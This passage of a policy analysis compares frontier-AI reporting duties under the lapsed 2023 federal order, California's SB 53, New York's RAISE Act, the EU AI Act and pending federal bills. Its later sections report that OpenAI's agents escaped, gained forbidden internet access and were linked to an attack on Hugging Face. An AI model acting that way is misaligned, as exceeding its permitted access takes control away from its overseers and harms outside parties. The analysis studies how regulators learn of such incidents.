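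The powers were next due to expire on 30 September 2026. A provision in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, as part of a stopgap government funding bill. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and it became law on 2 September.

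Congress had not agreed on another extension by 30 November, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected a new stopgap lasting until February or March. The September law extended the DPA through a separate provision, which Congress would have to include again.

A longer-term bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August.

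The bill would strengthen the power that Biden used by raising the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, though that is still a trivial sum for a frontier developer. It would also let presidents use the Title I power to prioritize orders, which Hegseth threatened to use, only during declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That might not restrain a determined president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. But it would give officials less room to use Title I to halt models, which the Institute for Law & AI had thought they might be able to do.

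The 41–0 vote suggests both parties on the committee were comfortable with the government demanding information from companies. It doesn't show that they endorsed Biden's use of that power. The bill would create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and five other technologies affect national defence. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to explicitly authorise reports from AI developers, but the bill's changes to information-gathering are general and don't do so.

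### What the states copied

The clearest sign that the order served as a model is in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the same words the order had used.

The phrase reached SB 53 through an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) noted that the earlier bill used the order's threshold and added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that SB 1047 drew on concepts from the order.

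New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar pair of tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computation cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers later replaced much of the act with text from California's law.

The rest of SB 53 owes less to the order. The legislative analysis *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) traces the bill to SB 1047 and to recommendations from experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Those experts favoured transparency over detailed technical rules. The order may have influenced them too, but California had been debating its own bill for more than a year by then.

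The table compares the two state laws with the order.

| | 2023 order | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2024 to January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Aligned with California's |
| What developers report | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results, clusters | Public safety frameworks and model reports; confidential summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | The same public documents as in California; serious incidents |
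| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to halt a model | No clear power | None | No express power |

The states kept the order's threshold for reporting but changed most of the requirements. SB 53 does not require a company to tell California in advance that it will train a model, where its computers are, or who holds copies of its weights. The company must publish a general account of how it protects unreleased weights, but it can redact details that would help a thief. The state laws therefore mostly cover subjects that companies were already publishing something about.

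In supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A legal duty to share information can be useful even if companies already share it voluntarily, because they could otherwise stop. xAI weakened its safety framework the month before Newsom signed SB 53.

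### What the states added

SB 53's most important addition is that a large developer must follow its own published safety framework or risk a penalty. If the framework rules out releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability, the developer would break the law by releasing one. Under the 2023 order, a company could describe its safety policy to BIS and then ignore it.

The company still writes the framework, though, and can change it. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be subject to these rules. A developer that badly wanted to release a model could afford that, but the publicity and lawsuits that might follow would probably be too damaging.

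SB 53 also protects employees who handle the most serious AI risks if they report dangers or violations to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Chaudhry had asked BIS for an anonymous channel in 2024. The law does not protect contractors because legislators removed them from the bill.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This resembles the quarterly reporting that BIS proposed. CCIA, which had called BIS's timetable too burdensome, joined two other trade groups in calling California's unnecessary. They also worried that hackers might steal the summaries.

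Most of these duties exempt smaller companies, but the order did not. The same trade groups objected that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish only basic information about the model, though it must still report serious incidents.

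### How the incident rules became narrower

Because of late amendments to SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The California Legislature noted that the amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Under the final law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to the state.

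The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. SB 1047 had been stricter still. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, it set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and, unlike SB 53, required a "kill switch". Such a switch lets a developer shut down its own model but does not give officials the authority to order a shutdown.

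New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

New York's RAISE Act moved much closer to California's law but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A new specialised office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules and enforce parts of the law, while the attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The office may therefore be able to clarify what companies must report without waiting for legislators to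 amend the law. Penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

### Filings and enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the public still can't tell how many reports California has received, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests. Outsiders had the same difficulty with BIS. But unlike BIS, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, from 1 January 2027, with company names removed.

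A low incident count in the first yearly summary would not show that developers had a safe year. The definition of an incident excludes most near misses and most escapes that injure nobody. Such problems might appear in the confidential assessments of internal risks, but the summary does not have to cover those.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' escapes, seeking civil penalties and an injunction. When a developer breaks SB 53's reporting rules or its own safety framework, the law lets the attorney general seek only civil penalties, so an injunction would have to rest on other state law. An injunction restricting OpenAI's testing would show that a state can sometimes restrain a developer without a specific power to halt models, but it would come long after the danger that prompted the lawsuit. New York has no enforcement record because its law has not yet taken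 effect.

California can pass incident reports to the federal government, which partly solves the problem of information staying in one agency. It can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict about incidents. Biden's order would not have qualified, because it did not require incident reports.

### The European Union's stronger version

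The EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain models and gives the regulator power over those models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission can ask a company to fix a problem, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

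These duties took effect in August 2025, but the act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later, on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge whether those powers make companies' reports more useful. The power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so the Commission could not use it to stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

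The EU did not get this approach from Biden's order, which came two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. But the act is a counterexample to the argument that reporting has to come first, with powers added once officials understand the technology. The EU legislated for both together and gave companies a year of reporting before enforcement began.

### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has not passed a replacement for the reporting duty. Senator Mark Warner proposed one that would have required developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before its release and to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Opponents blocked the bill in September 2026.

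Warner's bill would have given officials more time with a model than Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days and lets companies refuse. It would also have filled the order's largest gap by requiring incident reports.

Its 30-day deadline is slower than California's 15-day one, but how broadly a law defines a reportable incident matters more. If OpenAI had treated the forbidden internet access its staff saw in late May as a reportable incident, even a 30-day deadline would have required a report before the July attack on Hugging Face. If the clock had started only when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, even a 72-hour deadline would not have expired until two days after the public announcement.

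Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He opposed a general pause but called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei does have a commercial interest, since a large company can absorb the cost of evaluators and delays more easily than a small rival. But his plan would also give officials authority over Anthropic's training, nine months after the Pentagon threatened to take control of how the military could use its model.

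To block dangerous training runs, officials would need to know what each developer planned to train, when it would start and which computers it would use. The states don't collect this information. Officials can't stop a run if they learn about it only when the finished model goes on sale, or never learn about it because the company keeps the model for internal use. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report planned training and large clusters, so it would be a more useful starting point than SB 53 or the RAISE Act for a law that let officials block training.
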